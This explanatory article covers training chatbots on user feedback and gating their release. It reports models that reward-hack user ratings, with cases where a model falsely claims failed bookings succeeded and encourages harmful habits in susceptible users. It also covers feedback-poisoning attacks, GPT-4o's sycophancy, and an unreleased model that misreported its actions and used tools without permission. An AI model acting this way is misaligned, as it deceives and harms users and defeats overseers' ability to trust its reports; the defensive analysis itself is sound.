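The live test covered at least a million prompts per version. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, which makes the smaller gain look more certain than it is. If each user sent 20 messages with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the smaller gain's p-value would rise from 0.034 to about 0.13. The 28% gain would still be clearly significant.

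Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores because only the differences between scores matter. A difference of 0.25 means that an average answer from the version without hearts would beat one from the most heavily trained version about 56% of the time. It would beat one from the version with a weight of 0.1 about 52% of the time.

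The most heavily trained version also tended to end conversations. It overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because hearts, like the thumbs-ups on Meta's chat characters, often come at the end of a pleasant chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

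Goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points, and if the additional replies attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

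A better predictor wouldn't necessarily have prevented any of this, because the existing one correctly predicted that users would give the two trained versions more hearts. The problem was that a heart measures something narrower than the quality of an answer. Han and colleagues found that their predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. They suggest counting the reward for hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a warm goodbye gets no reward for hearts if it leaves a question unanswered.

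### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Cursor argues that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a problem.

This is plausible for code that fails as soon as someone runs it. But Jackson and colleagues make the argument conditional on a reward that captures what users want, and the reward didn't do that in either of Composer's failures. Cursor also found the excess of clarifying questions through its own monitoring. The flattering GPT-4o update had real users too, as did Meta's model, where users' heart reactions encouraged the goodbyes and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the replies.

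Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and mind it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users don't notice a hack or don't mind it. They trained a small Llama model over several rounds on positive and negative ratings from language models playing the users.

In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users gave bad ratings when the chatbot reported the problem. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. A real traveller would eventually discover that the ticket was missing, but only after giving the rating, and someone who decided not to travel might never learn that the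 booking had failed.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful habit, such as drug use. Only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the others preferred sound advice, so a model that treated everyone alike would get worse feedback by encouraging the habit. But the conversations contained clues about each user's character, and the model learned to encourage the susceptible 2% while giving the rest sound advice. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

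Two safeguards worked only in part. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but talked more users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. The model that targeted 2% of users did no worse on these tests than the original model, because the tests don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour. A team therefore needs to examine replies separately for each kind of user it trained on.

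These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit susceptible users if the conversation reveals who they are, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly, which is some evidence that real people reward replies that serve them badly.

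In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later studied misalignment in models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) examines whether a model that learns continuously can become misaligned even without susceptible users. Its simulated users only give general praise or state harmless preferences about explanations, and they readily accept refusals.

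Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for faults that users notice before they respond. For other faults, a team needs evidence from outside the feedback loop, such as whether the booking exists. The team should use that evidence in the reward as well as on a dashboard, because otherwise training will continue to favour the lie.

### Feedback from dishonest users

Some people give false feedback on purpose. In an interleaving test, they can distort the choice between two existing rankers. They may also be able to put new content into a model that is trained on their feedback.

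Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user can corrupt a model through feedback without special access. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies, and mixed that user's votes with ordinary feedback. Training on the mixture made models with about seven billion parameters state invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code, including for other users. A few hundred interactions were enough to cause this. The effect occurred with two training methods and did not noticeably lower scores on general tests, so a routine check for regressions would probably miss it.

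In Hillel and colleagues' main set-up, malicious examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000. A large company collects far more feedback, so the same attacker would contribute a much smaller share. But the researchers cite evidence from other kinds of data poisoning that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If that also holds for votes, a larger user base gives less protection than the smaller share suggests.

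Limiting the number of votes used from each account would make attacks harder. If an attack takes 200 votes and the company uses at most five from any account, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. The limit discards few votes if most users vote only occasionally. The company can also use votes for tone and format but require another source for facts and code.

Meta kept hostile feedback in its training data because Han and colleagues found that filtering out votes for unsafe answers brought little improvement. They relied on the separate safety reward instead. A safety reward can penalise an abusive reply, but it may not detect a false claim about a company's profits, and the heart predictor was bad at judging facts.

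### When dissatisfied users leave

People who stop using a product also stop giving feedback, so a company can lose the users it serves worst and see its ratings improve. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. 600 like long, friendly answers, and 80% of them are satisfied. The other 400 want short answers, and 40% of them are satisfied. That makes 640 satisfied users, or 64%. If half of the second group leaves and 40% of those who stay are satisfied, 560 of the remaining 800 users are satisfied, or 70%. The rate has risen by six percentage points, although nobody is happier and the company has 80 fewer satisfied users.

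People who like long answers now give 75% of the feedback instead of 60%, so the next version, trained on this feedback, suits them even better and more of the other users leave. The feedback loop in search is similar, except that the missing feedback there is about results users never saw, while here it is from users who left.

There is little direct evidence about how strong this effect is in language model products. The closest study is *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, by Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026). They started from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Democrats were more likely to choose Claude and Republicans more likely to choose Grok. They then trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, one model on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other on feedback from an audience of 90% Republicans.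 On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two models in a pair chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family.

The researchers chose such lopsided audiences to make an effect visible. With gentler training, the models in a pair differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. Some differences came from chance variation in training, but in every run the models moved apart in the expected political direction.

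In a separate simulation, 5,000 users chose repeatedly among four models, and each model learned from the users it attracted. Small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Shuffling the feedback among the models largely stopped this growth. In a small training experiment, drawing both models' feedback from the whole population had a similar effect, reducing their disagreement from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. Nobody has yet tested whether the differences this training produces would lead real users to switch models.

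A company can apply both of the search remedies to its own users. The first is to give more weight to feedback from groups that have shrunk. In the example, counting each of the 200 remaining people who want short answers twice restores the original satisfaction rate of 64%. But those who stayed may be less bothered by long answers than those who left, and if the whole group has gone, there is no feedback to weight. The second is to keep giving a random share of new users a version with shorter answers, so that the company continues to get feedback from people who would otherwise leave early. To learn about those who have already gone, it has to contact them and ask why they left.

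## Deciding whether to release a model on user metrics

Search and recommendation companies decide whether to release a new ranker in two main stages. They first discard weak candidates with a fast paired test, then run an A/B test for several weeks to check whether the remaining candidates improve what the company cares about. In April 2025, OpenAI's user data suggested that people preferred the answers from an updated GPT-4o and came back more often, but the company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

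### What each stage can veto

At Airbnb, engineers first run a new ranker on old search logs. Zhang and colleagues report that this takes one or two hours but isn't very accurate, because the logs only record how users reacted to listings they saw under the old ranker. The engineers then run an interleaved test on a small share of traffic, and finally an A/B test that takes weeks.

Normally, only candidates that win the interleaved test go on to an A/B test, and a win alone isn't enough for release. Suppose a team has 30 candidates, and 10 of them are real improvements. That is about the rate at Microsoft, where *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of tested ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve. If the interleaved test gets the direction right 82% of the time, which is how often it agreed with A/B tests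 at Airbnb, it passes about 8 of the 10 improvements and 4 of the other 20. The team then runs 12 A/B tests instead of 30, but misses two good ideas.

A loss in interleaving shouldn't be final if the new ranker's strength is in the list as a whole, such as its variety, because interleaving breaks up the list. For such cases, Airbnb runs both rankers on every search but shows the user only one list. If the user books a listing that was third in the visible list and ninth in the hidden one, the ranker that placed it third gets the credit. Over 30 experiments, the results had a correlation of 0.65 with later A/B tests, about the same as for interleaving. A chatbot company can't copy this method directly, because a user who likes an answer hasn't chosen an item that also has a position in the hidden answer.

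The A/B test can rule out a candidate that improves its target metric but harms something else. In one Bing test, extra site links raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement, probably because they took up space on the page. The team then showed fewer ads per query to save space. The revised version still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, with no measurable harm to users.

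Engineers can also throw out a result because the test was faulty. Airbnb checks that each ranker's listings came first equally often, and treats the experiment as invalid if they didn't. Kohavi and colleagues recommend constantly running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these tests should look significant at the usual threshold, and a much higher share points to a fault in the testing system.

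### The fault that improved Bing's numbers

A two-stage process is only as good as the outcome its second stage measures. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search over the long term. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a fault during one experiment made Bing show people very poor results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

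People searched again because the first results hadn't helped. They also clicked more ads because the worse results made the ads relatively more relevant. A team that released any change that increased searches and ad clicks would have made the search engine worse.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

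A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters fix the number of users when they divide them into groups, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves, because people find answers faster, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its measure for judging experiments.

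In an invented example, users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and a fault changes this to 9 sessions with 2.5 queries each. Queries per user rise from 20 to 22.5 (12.5%), while sessions per user fall by 10%. The fault would therefore pass under the old measure but fail under the new one. Kohavi and colleagues don't report what happened to sessions per user in the real experiment.

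However, sessions per user hardly ever changes much. Kohavi, in *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, puts the typical change in a Bing experiment at close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A 2% gain would be eight standard deviations away, so Kohavi would first look for an error. Running the test longer may not help, because the margin of error on the percentage change didn't shrink with time for several of Bing's key measures. Sessions per user is therefore more useful for catching a serious failure than for choosing between two good candidates.

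### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used more recent data.

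OpenAI engineers made many versions of a model and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

OpenAI then gave HH to its expert testers for what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them found that the model felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team also thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

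The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so nobody could support the objection with a measurement.

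The company had to choose between good metrics and a few experts' impressions, and it chose the metrics:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, users complained about absurd praise. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.
- Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
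- On Monday 28 April, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was definite that it had added the thumbs reward, that its offline and A/B tests had looked good, that some testers had been uneasy, and that it had released the model because users seemed to like it.

OpenAI was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the reward based on thumbs ratings had probably added to the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, reporting that staff found the cause was too much weight on exchanges users had liked. Training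 the same update again without the thumbs reward would settle the question, but OpenAI's account doesn't include that experiment.

### Which search safeguards would have caught it

Users preferred the flattering model, so a more sensitive paired test would only have made OpenAI surer of that preference.

HH would probably have passed on Bing's measure too, because it raised daily return visits. Return visits are some evidence that search results were good, since people who get bad results have a reason to try another search engine. But users who enjoy a model's praise have a reason to come back whether or not the praise is true. OpenAI's tests may have been too short to show whether these users would have tired of it.

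OpenAI also had evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that use caused the harm, but a rise in use still can't count as proof that a model serves people well.

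Human judgment was the safeguard that came closest to working. Search companies check click data against trained judges' grades, and at a commercial search engine the two mostly agreed. When the two disagree, a team should find out why before releasing anything. OpenAI's expert testers disagreed with the user metrics but could not stop the release. Participants in experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly, so it isn't surprising that the experts noticed a problem that users in the A/B test missed.

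A slower rollout would have limited the damage, since OpenAI went from a small test to all users in about a day. It might also have delayed discovery of the problem, because people in the A/B test had liked HH and the objections came from the most vocal users once everyone had it.

A long-term comparison group could have caught a problem that OpenAI's A/B test was poorly suited to detect. An A/B test normally compares a new version with the current one, so if each update is a little more flattering than the last, every comparison can look harmless. After users complained about HH, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included the March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH and kept because it was better at maths, science and coding.

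Bing kept 10% of eligible users out of its experiments and changed the group once a year, according to Kohavi's *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*. A chatbot company could likewise leave some users on an old model for months. But if it compared the groups only on return visits, the more flattering models might win, so it would have to measure something else as well.

### OpenAI's release rules since the rollback

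Before April 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had also promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

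OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. But it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Bing used the same reasoning, to which HH is a counterexample.

The commercial pressure soon returned. GPT-5, released the same month, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

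Those signals included side-by-side choices, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices. Early versions trained heavily on them hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the model was popular with users. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

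When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. A company that lets behaviour tests block a release should expect to disappoint some users who sincerely prefer the rejected model.

By September 2026, OpenAI was applying such vetoes before release was in question. It describes an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's alignment, or how well the model keeps to what people want it to do, that could block the model from use inside the company.

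The clearest use of a veto came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it had become worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

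This shows that OpenAI will give up a more capable model because of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about a case like HH, because none of these reports mentions an A/B test in which users preferred the model. Lying about completed work is also easier to identify as a fault than being too warm.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a chatbot company with 4 million users wants to replace its current model. All numbers in this example are invented. Before any test begins, the team writes down a limit for each measure and agrees that a candidate must meet all three:

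| Test | Limit fixed in advance | Result for the candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 side-by-side choices, in random order | Win rate clearly above 50% | 54.0%, give or take 2.2 points | Pass |
| A/B test, 200,000 users per group: share who return in week four | A fall of more than 0.5 points ruled out | 40.8% against 40.0%, a rise of 0.8 give or take 0.3 | Pass |
| 4,000 prompts in which the user is in the wrong: share of replies that endorse the user | A rise of more than 2 points ruled out | 13% against 8%, a rise of 5.0 give or take 1.3 | Fail |

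The team therefore doesn't release the candidate. If it had combined the results into one weighted score, the gains in preference and return visits could have outweighed the failure. The gains and the failure may even have the same cause, since users may prefer the new model because it takes their side.

The failure is also large enough to matter. If users hold 10 million conversations a week and one in 50 resembles the test prompts, wrong endorsements rise from 16,000 to 26,000 a week. The real increase may be smaller, because the team wrote the test prompts to be difficult.

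The team had to choose the limit and the number of prompts together. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error between two equally good models would be about 2.4 points, so the team would usually be unable to rule out a 2-point rise even if there were none. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is 1.2 points, and a model no worse than the old one passes about nine times in ten.

It also fixed the length of the A/B test, because a team that can stop whenever it likes will be tempted to stop when the results look good. Kohavi and colleagues describe how the owners of a new feature see its effect grow over the first few days and conclude that users are starting to like it, although such a trend is often to be expected anyway.

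The engineers suspect that the reward from thumbs ratings caused the failures, so they reduce its weight and train again. The new candidate wins 52.5% of side-by-side choices, and return visits rise by 0.2 points, give or take 0.3. On 4,000 new prompts, its rate of wrong endorsements is 0.3 points higher than the old model's, give or take 1.2. The engineers use new prompts because they have studied the failures on the first set and might have fixed only those. This candidate meets all three limits, although users like it less than the one the team rejected.

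The team releases the new model to everyone except 200,000 randomly chosen users, who keep the old one for six months. Every month it asks some people in both groups whether the advice they got the month before turned out well. After six months, return visits are still slightly higher with the new model. But among 4,000 replies from each group, 57% of people with the new model say the advice turned out well, against 60% with the old one. The 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so it is probably real. The team had agreed in advance to reopen the decision if this share fell significantly.

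When the team compares return visits, it counts everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who have stopped using the product. Otherwise a model that drives away dissatisfied users would look better because they would no longer be counted. The team can't do the same for the survey, because people who have left rarely reply, so it also reports how many people in each group answered. The held-back users still get urgent safety fixes, although this makes the comparison less exact.

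By then, most users will have received several later updates, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates. This makes it harder to tell which one did the harm, but it also reveals gradual change. Suppose four updates in a row each raise the rate of wrong endorsements by 0.6 points. Each passes the test against the version before it, because the team can rule out a rise of more than 2 points. Together they raise the rate by 2.4 points, which the team will see only if it also tests against the model it held back.
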